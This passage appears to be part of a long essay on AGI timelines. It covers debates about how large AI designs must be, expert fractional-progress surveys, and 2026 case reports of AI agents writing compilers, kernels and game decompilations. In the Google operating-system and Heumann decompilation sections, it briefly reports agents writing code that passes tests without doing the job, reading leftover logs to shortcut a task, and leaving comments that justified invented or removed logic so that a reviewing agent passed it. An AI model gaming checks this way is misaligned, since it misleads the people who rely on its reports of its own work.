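The difference in size between a design and what develops from it is easier to measure in a neural network than in a brain. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program for training language models, defines the model in about 300 lines of code and trains it in about 300 more. It can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 124 million *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The 600 lines take up roughly 25 thousand bytes. At two bytes each, the parameters take up about 250 million bytes, or about 10,000 times as much.

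This comparison leaves out PyTorch, the software library that nanoGPT relies on. PyTorch has a role like that of *c* in the inequality above. It is a lot of code, but researchers use the same code for networks that recognize faces or predict the weather.

Learned complexity can also grow while the design stays almost the same. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion with nearly the same architecture. Writing one line of code for every parameter of GPT-3 would have taken 47 million person-years at Wheeler's rate, so the argument from size would have ruled the model out.

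The information in those parameters comes mostly from text that people wrote and OpenAI collected, and extracting it takes a great deal of computing power. So the argument could still be made with data and computation, instead of programmers, as the scarce resources. That version is more sensible, but the number of lines in an operating system is not evidence for it.

The hand-designed part of a leading model is also much larger than nanoGPT, because engineers write software to coordinate thousands of chips, filter the data and build practice tasks. The last stretch to AGI may require far more design than AI's current abilities did. The figures so far show only that a system can contain vastly more than anyone wrote by hand.

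### Thousands of parts or a missing insight

If a large design consists of many separate parts, each narrow AI could be a piece of an eventual AGI. The commenter komponisto defended this view in a 2010 comment on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong post about the credibility of Yudkowsky and his institute, now called MIRI. Komponisto agreed with most of Yudkowsky's claims but could not accept that AGI was only decades away, "as opposed to a century or two".

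Komponisto saw building AGI as a daunting engineering project, like colonizing Mars or maybe Pluto, that would require assembling thousands to millions of narrow AI components. Yudkowsky and his colleagues seemed to treat it more like an unsolved problem in mathematics, which a few people in a basement might suddenly solve with the right idea. This explains why Komponisto expected AGI later than people who thought it was fundamentally different from narrow AI, despite thinking that the two differed mainly in quantity.

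Another reader objected to the comparison with Mars. Engineers can list what a Mars colony needs, such as rockets, fuel and life support, but nobody knew how to make such a list for AI. Komponisto's side could reply that someone might work out the list later.

Yudkowsky asked what would happen once someone had a thousand narrow components, "besides 'then a miracle occurs'". Komponisto answered that the machine would have so many abilities, such as playing chess, walking and booking flights, that its total effect on the world would match a human's. Komponisto added that a machine with only 900 components might be more like a chess-playing squirrel that could search the web. Yudkowsky then asked whether a thousand animal species with a thousand different abilities would equal a human if they cooperated. A third participant couldn't see how abilities such as shooting down insects with water,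 as archer fish do, or moving each eye independently, as chameleons do, would add up to reading.

Komponisto thought they could, if a powerful enough optimization process controlled how they cooperated. Another commenter, who like Yudkowsky used "intelligence" and "optimization" almost interchangeably, found this circular. Komponisto explained that the process was whatever built the machine, such as a team of programmers or natural selection, not something inside it. The process might not look clever, only like a lot of trial and error.

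Yudkowsky also said that the genome is too small for millions of components to be plausible, a point he credited to Carl Shulman. With Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes for the brain, a million separately designed parts would get 25 bytes each, or one line of code. A thousand parts would get a thousand lines each, which is at least possible. The brain has far more than a thousand working units, but many are copies. Kurzweil's example is a circuit of four types of neuron that the cerebellum repeats about ten billion times. Myers objected that each copy differs in its shape and connections, but he also said that the genome doesn't specify those differences, so they don't use any of its bytes.

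The genome is therefore evidence against the largest version of komponisto's picture, but it doesn't show that a single insight would be enough. People who favor a general mechanism argue instead that some ability that evolved for other purposes must carry over to new fields, because humans do biochemistry and nuclear engineering, and evolution never had a chance to produce parts for either.

### Lumpy and smooth progress

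Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the same question in 2008, in a blog debate later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson calls a design "lumpy" if its quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. His main historical case is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build still better ones. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

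Hanson doubted that traveling through time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much. He thought useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that how quickly a project's output feeds back into its own ability also matters, and that this explained why human brains, unlike Engelbart, took over the world.

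In 2019 Hanson still thought AGI was probably at least a century away. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that intelligence consists mainly of many tools, none of them fully general, and that researchers could not yet reproduce even an insect's ability to do many small things reliably in a messy environment. He gave the example of locomotives, whose best speed and efficiency improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He also pointed to academic citations, where the few most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of the total. This pattern is about the same in every field.

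Citations are a doubtful measure of this because a method that everyone uses may be cited no more often than one that was briefly fashionable. The locomotives are better evidence, but they show how an existing kind of machine improved, while people who expect a missing insight are thinking of the invention of a new kind.

Lumpiness matters for timelines because it changes how widely a forecast should spread. Suppose AGI needs *k* insights, one after another, that each has the same constant chance of arriving in any year, and that the whole sequence takes 200 years on average. Then

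$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where the standard deviation is a measure of how far the actual time tends to fall from the average.

| Insights needed | Standard deviation | Chance of AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% |
| 2 | 141 years | 1.8% |
| 4 | 100 years | 0.08% |
| 100 | 20 years | practically zero |

In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson describes both ends of this table. If progress comes in one big lump, after two centuries on average, he says there is a 0.5% chance of AGI next year, which is enough to worry about. If progress is smooth, he says AGI will take as long as expected, give or take 10%.

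The model also shows when narrow progress is informative. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 more rolls, no matter how many they have already made. Similarly, if a field lacks a single insight, the expected wait is still 200 years after 50 years of better chess programs and translators. But if the field needs a hundred insights and has found 50, anyone who can count them can tell that it is halfway there.

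Hanson concedes that someone who has no idea how much work remains can't use smooth progress to predict when AGI will arrive, because the threshold could be anywhere. To judge how much remains, he relied on people with long experience in AI, and said he would be very surprised to find one with broad experience who thought AGI was almost there. Such people are easier to find in 2026, and Amodei is one. Either they have learned something about the remaining distance or, as Hanson would probably suspect, impressive demonstrations have made them too optimistic, as happened in earlier AI booms. He listed observations that would change his mind about intelligence, including single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance and important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

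### Neolithic tools

Commenters argued more sharply about programming methods under another LessWrong post, Alexander Kruel's *Ben Goertzel on Charity*. Goertzel had cofounded OpenCog, a project to build AGI. One commenter, who claimed to know more about software than about AI, said that even with the correct general idea, building AGI with current methods would be like building an airplane "with Neolithic tools". The commenter said that software was too brittle, as Lanier had also complained, and that nobody knew when that would change.

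Another reader replied that people predict AGI in 300 years because the problem feels that difficult. We can see that Neolithic tools are inadequate for building an airplane because we understand both, but we can't judge today's tools for AGI this way because we don't understand its design. A problem that nobody understands may turn out to have an easy solution.

The first commenter then argued that OpenCog could succeed only if some AGI program was simple enough for existing software technology and its developers also had the right idea of how to write it. The commenter thought each condition was improbable and the combination "vanishingly unlikely". The other reader pointed out that this was a new argument, which might be a good reason to doubt OpenCog but didn't show that it was the tools that were missing.

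Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, objected that the project's roadmap did not promise AGI in a few years. The critic found that it listed "Full-On Human Level AGI" as a milestone for 2019 to 2021. Pitt also asked what magical tools the critic was waiting for, and said that software would never improve if nobody tried to build anything.

OpenCog missed its milestone, so the critic's doubts about the project were justified. The critic's doubts about software technology have held up less well. Much of what AI can do now came from training programs simple enough for ordinary teams to write, a condition the critic thought improbable. Tools did matter, because graphics processors and libraries such as PyTorch made training far easier, but most of them arrived within about a decade. Another participant in the OpenCog discussion came closer to what happened, writing that evolution produced intelligence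 without insight, so hard work without much understanding might be enough too, particularly with the tools of machine learning.

### The tools of the future

In a 2017 essay on why no event will serve as a fire alarm for AGI, Yudkowsky developed the point about how difficult the problem feels to researchers. He said that leading researchers who wrote popular articles about how distant AGI was typically gave three reasons: they did not know how to build it with present technology, they knew how much painstaking work even the current results required, and they saw in their daily work how stupid AI systems still were.

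He answered the first with cases from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. An outsider is in a worse position than Wright or Fermi, because the date depends on what the best-informed people in a field know, and even most people in the field know less.

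A reader who worked on applications of AI replied that this was true but not probabilistic enough, since seeing no signs of AGI in the published research is still weak evidence that it isn't close. Yudkowsky also takes his cases from the few famous inventions that surprised their inventors. He acknowledges that people were saying "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. He concludes that the statement carries little information either way, and his examples support that.

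His answer about painstaking work depends on how quickly tools improve. He asked people on Twitter how many years it takes for anything the whole research community can do with neural networks to become something one computer science graduate can do in a week. The most common answer was five. Better processors, software and training methods had made the hardest work of 2012 fairly routine by 2017. Companies don't pay engineers well to do routine work, so engineers move on to whatever is barely possible, and their jobs always feel hard. They would feel almost equally hard whether AGI were three years away or fifty, so an engineer's sense of difficulty should hardly change a forecast.

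This is a good reason to discount the feeling, but the five-year rule only covers how soon something that experts can barely do becomes easy. Nobody can build AGI yet, and the rule gives no estimate of when the impossible becomes barely possible. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does. He says that to know AGI is decades away, people would need to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to obtain, and that after the next breakthrough they still won't know how many more they need.

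He had tested the confidence of such forecasts at a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One named a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored between 50 and 60%. The Winograd forecast held for its two years, but a language model reached 90% in 2019, which suggests that a researcher who is right about the next two years may still have little idea of what will happen in the third.

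### What trained models suggest about each view

Large language models fit neither komponisto's picture nor the basement very well. One training process taught them to translate, play chess and write code, and improving it usually improved many abilities at once. Nobody assembled them from separate programs for each task. Yet researchers who look inside the networks find many specialized features and circuits, so komponisto may have been right that a general mind has many parts but wrong that engineers would have to build and connect them. Training is also fairly similar to the optimization process komponisto described, in which unintelligent trial and error shapes how the parts interact. It therefore gives at least a partial answer to Yudkowsky's question about what makes the parts work together as a general mind.

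Hanson can point to the thousands of refinements in data, hardware and training behind each generation of models. His opponents can point to the *transformer*, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all leading language models have used since. It looks like the kind of lump he asked to see, although its full effect depended on years of small improvements and far larger computers.

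These models make narrow progress more informative than it was when a chess program could only play chess. If one method produces skill in programming, translation and mathematics, then a gain in one skill that comes from improving the method is some evidence about the others. How closely the abilities rise together is a statistical question. But such gains are poor evidence about anything the method can't yet do at all. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' table could come from a missing insight or from unfinished engineering, and we can't tell which from its gains on other abilities.

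## Operating systems and compilers written by AI agents

According to the argument from size, an operating system is close to the limit of what programmers can build, and a mind is far beyond it. In 2026, AI agents wrote a compiler and several operating systems in days or weeks. An *AI agent* is an AI model that uses tools such as a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. Most of these projects centered on a *kernel*, the core of an operating system, which divides memory and processor time among programs and controls the hardware.

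The evidence is a handful of case reports, some written by the company that sells the model. Each describes a project that worked, and nobody has counted the projects that failed, so the reports are a bad guide to how often agents succeed. But a single success refutes the claim that something will stay impossible for centuries.

### A compiler that builds Linux

The most detailed report is Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from February 2026. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by putting a file with the task's name in a shared folder, did the work, and started on another.

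The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. They had no internet access. Their compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. At the rate Wheeler used for Red Hat Linux, one programmer would take about 27 years to write 100,000 lines.

Carlini lists several limits of the agents' compiler. Starting Linux on an x86 PC requires some 16-bit code, which Linux limits to 32 kilobytes. The compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so GCC, the standard free compiler, compiles that part instead. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs. The compiler fails on some projects, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off. Carlini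 calls the quality of the compiler's source code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly couldn't, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. Lanier suspected that some bad programming habits would outlast human programmers, and he seems to have been right. The agents duplicated existing functions so often that Carlini assigned one of them to merge the duplicates.

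The limit has moved quickly, though. When Carlini gave the same project to earlier models, the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The next model produced one that compiled Linux, which he had not expected anywhere near so early in 2026.

Chris Lattner, who started the widely used LLVM compiler project, reviewed the code and generally thought well of it. According to Willison (2026), Lattner thinks that AI automates the implementation of software, which makes design and stewardship more important, and that rewriting and translating existing programs is increasingly work for AI. Writing a C compiler is close to rewriting an existing program, since people have been writing C compilers for about fifty years.

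### Google's operating system

In May 2026, Google (2026) announced that its agents had built an operating system from scratch that could run a free version of the game Doom. The project used 93 agents, 15,314 calls to the model and 2.6 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and it cost $916.92. mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) quotes a post in which Google said the work took 12 hours. The agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. An earlier and larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed at the task.

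Google divided the work among seven roles. Some agents planned, some wrote code, and some tried to break it. An auditor looked for cheating, because when a task is too hard for a model, it may write code that passes a test without doing the job. The team had already caught its agents taking a similar shortcut. The first complete system appeared suspiciously fast because the agents had been reading conversations from past runs that the team had forgotten to delete. The system Google announced came from a new run with safeguards.

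Google says the operating system is bare-bones. It can't do floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with fractions, and it has no sandboxing to isolate untrusted programs. Google also acknowledges that undergraduates commonly write basic operating systems and that many public examples exist.

In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ask how much the demonstration establishes. Google wrote that nobody guided or corrected the final run, but it did not define human intervention or explain whether anyone had approved, restarted or fixed anything by hand. It also did not say how many attempts preceded the successful one. Google raised the concern that the agents had only regurgitated existing systems, but it reported no comparison of their code with public code. Outsiders can't make that comparison because Google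 did not release the code, prompt or logs.

If one run in twenty succeeds and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, an operating system costs about $18,000 rather than $917. The higher figure is roughly what the C compiler cost, and is still very little for an operating system.

Rabanser and colleagues also call the claim of a "single prompt" misleading, because Google mentions further down that its prompts were many thousands of lines long. Google's wording suggests that these lines were standing instructions for the seven roles, and it offers the same setup to customers for other projects. If the instructions contain nothing about operating systems, this criticism is much weaker, but that can't be checked because the instructions are unpublished.

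The critics still count the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. One reader asked how the critics could conclude this when Google had not published enough to show whether its agents got stuck. The objection is easier to answer because Google's demonstration is not the only case.

### Kernels for Windows and Linux programs

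In June 2026, Matt Suiche had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 write a kernel organized like the one in Windows. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (Suiche, 2026) describes the work in the voice of an AI assistant. The model wrote about 5,100 lines in 38 minutes of active work, and the kernel booted in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer. Skeptics asked how often anyone could compile and boot a kernel in that time. A boot takes about eight seconds, and the model needed very few because it had already found two serious bugs with quick tests.

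The 38-minute kernel could not run any outside program. Over the next eight days, Suiche used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to extend it until it ran unmodified Windows drivers and a few small Microsoft programs, such as one that sorts lines of text. This work accounted for 97% of the models' turns in the project.

The kernel passed all fourteen of its self-tests after those 38 minutes, but the model had written the tests. If a model misunderstands what a scheduler should do, it can build the same error into both the scheduler and its test, and the test will pass. Suiche makes this point in *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II* and adds that nobody had fuzzed the kernel (fed it large numbers of random inputs) or used tools that explore the possible orderings of parallel operations. The Microsoft programs are better evidence than the self-tests because the model didn't write them and couldn't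 adjust them to suit its kernel.

The largest of these kernels came in October. Gregory Kurtzer's *Ginux* describes an 11-day project in which one OpenAI agent wrote a kernel that shares no code with Linux but runs Linux programs unchanged. Kurtzer cofounded CentOS and later launched Rocky Linux, both free Linux systems. TechSpot's *CentOS co-founder creates a Linux-compatible kernel in just 11 days* (2026) reports that Ginux has about 139,000 lines of code and tests and can boot Rocky Linux 10 to a normal multi-user system. The model cost about $8,000 to use, according to *CentOS创始人用Codex在11天内编写13.9万行Rust内核Ginux，可启动Rocky Linux 10* (2026) from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

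Kurtzer set the architecture, the milestones and the criteria for passing each one, and the agent wrote, ran and repaired the code. According to 虎嗅网, he told readers that unguided "vibe coding", in which a person mostly accepts whatever the model writes, would not have worked. Ginux therefore shows what an agent can do when guided by an expert who already knows how a kernel should be built, which is a lesser achievement than building one alone.

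### From booting to everyday use

These kernels are a long way from the operating systems that people complained about.

| | 38-minute kernel | Ginux | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5,100 lines | 139,000 lines, including tests | Tens of millions of lines |
| Hardware | Emulator only | Virtual machine only | Most kinds of computer, from phones to supercomputers |
| Outside programs | None | Some Linux programs | Nearly all Linux programs |
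| Security | No fuzzing | No independent audit | Decades of outside review, which still finds flaws |
| Development time | 38 minutes | 11 days | Since 1991 |

Ginux also shows how little of a kernel is needed to boot. Programs use system calls to get services from the kernel, and the version of Linux that Ginux imitates has 375 of them. TechSpot reports that Ginux fully implements 82, or 22%. Another 245 partly work, and Kurtzer deliberately blocked the other 48. Real Linux systems also exposed bugs that the project's own tests had missed, and a wider range of programs would presumably expose more.

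Hardware support is harder to produce quickly, because devices have quirks that appear only when someone runs the code on them. Maintenance can't be hurried at all. Rocky Linux 10 is due to receive security updates until 2035, and an 11-day project is no evidence that agents could, or couldn't, keep a kernel working that long while people add to it. Kurtzer himself says that compatibility, security and long-term maintenance "remain the real moat".

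Linux itself provides a little evidence about maintenance. In October 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had an AI agent write experimental patches for the part of the kernel that keeps recently used file data in memory. TechSpot reports that reviewers soon found a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in a certain order. The episode shows that the patches still needed people who could spot the bug, but not that AI is worse at the work, since human programmers make this mistake too. Around the same time, the kernel's maintainers agreed to stop requiring contributors to disclose AI-assisted code.

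### Work that comes with an answer key

Agents made equally fast progress in *decompilation*, the recreation of a program's source code from the compiled program. Hobbyists decompile old video games to move them to new machines or to modify them. On October 15, 2026, the site decomp.dev, which hosted such projects, announced that it was closing. Its administrator wrote that a moderately large game used to take several active contributors years, and that AI had sped up the work so much that the community had broken down. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, adds that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's creative software and Microsoft Office had appeared in the previous few days.

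Most of the game projects in the news had an unusually good way to check the work. The aim is to write code that the original compiler turns into a byte-for-byte copy of the game, and an agent can run this comparison repeatedly without human help. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) calls this the "answer key" and considers it central to the sudden progress, but it also credits better tools and the groundwork of volunteers, who had spent five or six years on some of the games. AI was largely completing the final part of the work, where such projects used to stall.

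Maurice Heumann tried to rebuild a first-person shooter with AI agents, starting with three to write code and one to review it. After a month, they had decompiled about 80% of the game, and it started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong. Heumann (2026) explains in *500+ Billion Tokens Later* that the agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed parts as unnecessary. They had also replaced simple memory accesses with lookups that were orders of magnitude slower, the kind of bloat Lanier hated.

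The reviewing agent had let much of this through because the writing agents had left comments that justified it. Heumann mainly blames the lack of an objective standard of correctness. He then added an automatic check that showed the agents whether each function matched the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the functions in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 now match byte for byte. He also changed other parts of the setup during the project, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is the closest to one in these reports.

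The agents that wrote the C compiler also needed a known correct answer to check their work against. When the 16 agents began to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it failed, an agent could compile more of those files with GCC until it found the ones causing the failure. The agents could then work on different bugs at once, but the method requires a correct C compiler to exist already.

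An existing system defines what the new program should do, so nobody has to invent the design, and models have probably seen similar code in training. It also gives the agent something to test against, which matters more as a task gets longer. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right finishes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. If an automatic check catches nine errors in ten and the agent fixes them, the error rate falls to 0.1% per step and the chance of finishing correctly rises to about 90%, even though the model is no more intelligent.

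### What remains of the barrier

At the rate and price of Ginux, 10,000 agents would write a trillion lines of code in about 22 years for $58 billion, compared with 27,000 years for 10,000 programmers. This would not work in practice, because the parts would never fit together. The C compiler was already hard to extend at 100,000 lines, a ten-millionth of the total. But the original estimate ran to centuries because it assumed the speed at which people write code, which is no longer the limit.

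People who believed that software this complex would be out of reach for centuries should therefore give up that belief. They can still argue that AGI is distant because nobody knows what program to write. An agent writing a kernel can use textbooks, published specifications and Linux, but there is no finished AGI whose output it could match byte for byte. Humans are an example of sorts, and for many questions a grader can compare a model's answer with an expert's. But finding out whether someone has run a company well may take years, and experts may disagree even then.

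AI-written operating systems and compilers are weaker evidence that AGI is near. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing AI-written kernels by 2026 was 90% if AGI is five years away and 60% if it is fifty years away. The 60% is fairly high because AI agents have so many existing kernels to learn from and so many ways to check their work. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise someone's confidence in the nearer date from 50% to 60%.

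Unlike a chess program, the models behind these systems are general-purpose. Google used teams of agents to build a photo editor and a program that learns board games by playing against itself, which shows real breadth, but only within software. The agents also had trouble with memory over long projects. In the compiler project, each session began with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent had to read notes that other sessions had left. Heumann's agents lost focus as their sessions grew longer, so he set a timer to prompt them every hour to reread their instructions. These workarounds were good enough for a compiler and a shooter, where the code records most of what the next agent needs to know. Much other work leaves no such record, and people who do it for years rely on what they have learned along the way.

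## Expert estimates of progress in separate fields of AI

Researchers who have spent twenty years in one field of AI should be able to judge its difficulty better than outsiders who watch demonstrations. Robin Hanson asked such researchers how much of the way to human-level ability their own field had come in twenty years, then calculated how long the rest would take at the same speed. An answer to his question is a *fractional-progress estimate*. The most common answer was 5%, which implies a wait of almost four centuries. The earliest answers date from 2012, so they can now be checked against fourteen years of results.

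### Hanson's question and the answers

Hanson did AI research from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA. In August 2012, a week after presenting a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI, he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that since 1992 the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability. He had noticed no acceleration. He thought progress had arguably slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed with him.

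The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw there was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges found that 26.7% of its sentences were true and 7.9% described something important in the video. Hanson thought, correctly, that this was a good result in 2012 for such a hard problem.

Over the next five years he asked researchers the same question at workshops and after talks, and collected about fifteen answers. He asked them to judge their field as people had understood it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they could define the field as whatever had worked since, and every field would look successful.

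AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers. The table below includes about half of them, and its last column shows the result of applying Hanson's arithmetic to each.

| Researcher and year of answer | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Human level at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Constraint satisfaction: finding values that obey a set of rules, as in a timetable | Already past human level 20 years earlier | By 1993 |
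| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 2093 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Knowledge representation: storing facts so that a program can reason with them | 10% | 2192 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Language | 10% | 2196 |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 2392 |
| Jeff Legault, 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 2396 |
| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | After 3990 |
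| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | After 5990 |

For a field that has covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole journey takes

$$\frac{20}{0.05} = 400 \text{ years}$$

of which 380 remain. Hanson's own conclusion in 2012 was looser. He wrote that there was probably at least a century to go at current rates, "and maybe a great many centuries". He later added that human-level AI probably requires human-level ability in most fields, so it should arrive some time after the typical field gets there.

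*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) cites the estimate to argue that AI was moving too slowly to produce AGI within ten years. The essay puts the probability of AGI in that time at no more than 1 or 2%.

### From percentages to dates

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) repeats the calculation with a larger sample. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. The paper uses 107 of the 111 answers and counts the remaining years from 2020.

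| Whose answers | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in their field (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years in their field (38 people) | 86 | 2106 |
| Under 10 years in their field (69 people) | 24 | 2044 |
| Those who judged machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| Those who judged a narrow subfield | 44 | 2064 |

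The figure of 372 years comes from Mitchell's answer alone. It is a total of 400 years minus the 20 that had passed by 2012 and the 8 between 2012 and 2020.

To get these dates, AI Impacts makes the simplifying assumptions that AI will keep progressing at the average speed the respondents had seen and that human-level AI will arrive when the median field reaches human level.

The second assumption is mostly a convention. If AGI required human-level performance in every field in Hanson's sample, it would arrive around the year 6000, the date implied by Husfeldt's estimate. If it required only a few fields, some of them might already be at human level. The median falls between these cases, but nobody has shown that an AI at human level in half the fields would count as AGI. AI Impacts also points out that some fields AGI needs may not exist yet.

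The first assumption explains much of the gap between veterans and newcomers. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance between 1996 and 2012, and another 10% between 2012 and 2016. Someone who joined in 1996 has seen the field cover 15% in 20 years, and at that average speed the rest would take another 113 years. Someone who joined in 2012 has seen it cover 10 of the remaining 95 points in four years, and at that speed the rest would take another 34 years. Their answers imply dates almost eighty years apart, even though they agree about everything that happened.

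In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their field was accelerating, which supports this explanation. But AI Impacts mentions another possibility, that less experienced researchers overrate the progress they have seen. Only eight people were in the group that had worked for twenty years, so the survey provides little evidence about which effect is larger.

The last two rows are also odd. If human-level machine learning implies human-level ability in each of its subfields, the whole field should reach that level last, but respondents put it twelve years ahead of the typical subfield. Those who judged the whole field may have been thinking mainly of the parts that were doing well, or may have meant something different by "human level".

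The same survey asked researchers directly for the year by which they thought human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2056, the same date that AI Impacts got from the fractions. The match may be luck, because other ways of asking about the date gave less consistent answers.

### The growth of computing power

Mark Xu, working from interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, objected that "at past rates" assumes a great deal about growth in computing power. In the twenty years before Hanson's first answers, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. If that growth produced 5% of the progress needed, the remaining 95% would take nineteen more such increases.

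Xu and Shulman did a more careful version for the 372-year figure. They assumed that the world economy keeps growing at 3.5% a year, so the budget for the largest training run grows about 10⁵-fold. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, which over 372 years makes the same budget go about 10⁴⁸ times as far. They started from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train:

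$$10^{23} \times 10^{5} \times 10^{48} = 10^{76} \text{ operations}$$

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would supply enough energy for roughly 10⁵⁵ erasures at room temperature, far fewer than the 10⁷⁶ operations in Xu and Shulman's extrapolation. They know that their extrapolation exceeds physical limits, which is part of their point. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation than 10⁷⁶ operations, so human-level AI can't require anything like that much. They conclude that the extrapolation must be wrong, and they blame the assumption that experts' percentages will keep rising at the same rate.

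They illustrate this with an investment. One dollar that grows at 10% a year takes about 242 years to become $10 billion. It takes 217 years to reach $1 billion, a tenth of the target, and only 24 more to cover the other nine tenths. Someone who multiplied the time to the first billion by ten would expect the whole process to take 2,174 years, which is nine times too long. On a logarithmic scale, the investor is a tenth of the way there after 24 years, when the dollar has become $10, and multiplying that time by ten gives the right answer.

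On this view, an expert who says "5%" is reporting something closer to the dollars than to the logarithm. Xu and Shulman add that chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's timespan and more than 90% of the growth in brain size, yet most people would rate an AI as clever as a chimpanzee at much less than 90% of the way to human level.

The investment comparison also fails if taken literally. If the share of the distance covered had risen in proportion to computing power, going from 5% to 100% would have required a twentyfold increase in computing power, which takes less than nine years at a rate of a thousandfold every twenty years. Mitchell's answer would then have put human-level analogical reasoning in 2021, and AGI soon after if other fields kept pace. So the objection is good evidence that 372 years is far too long, but it doesn't give a better estimate.

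The argument is also much weaker against the other samples. For the 142 years implied by experienced researchers' answers in the 2016 survey, Xu and Shulman get about 10⁴³ operations, which they consider extremely high but more arguable. The same calculation for the 36 years implied by all respondents' answers gives about 10²⁸, which is not absurd.

A defender of Hanson can reply that computing power was never the bottleneck. Researchers in 2012 with unlimited computers might still not have known what program to run, in which case the 10⁷⁶ operations are a by-product of waiting and don't measure what AGI requires. This reply is logically sound, but it has become less plausible for language, since GPT-3 went far beyond GPT-2 with nearly the same design. It may be more reasonable for robots, which also need data about physical contact that nobody can download.

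However, Hanson is not in a good position to use it, because he has suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of them hard to explore until hardware improves. If so, growth in computing power also speeds up the supply of ideas.

Another defence is that hardware will stop improving long before 372 years are up. AGI might then take centuries, but because of a shortage of computers, which Hanson did not ask his respondents about. So far, training compute has grown faster than Xu and Shulman assumed. The largest training runs passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025, a thousand times GPT-3's total. At their assumed growth rates, that increase would have taken about twenty years, but it took five because companies spent far more on each run.

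### How the estimates have held up

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, scored the oldest answers in a comment under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). He found Hanson's method "crazy" and thought it made terrible predictions in many fields. The 2022 scores are a useful starting point, but Christiano was judging from memory and a few quick tests. Zack M. Davis warned in the same discussion that it isn't hard to find reasons afterwards why events fit one's own view better.

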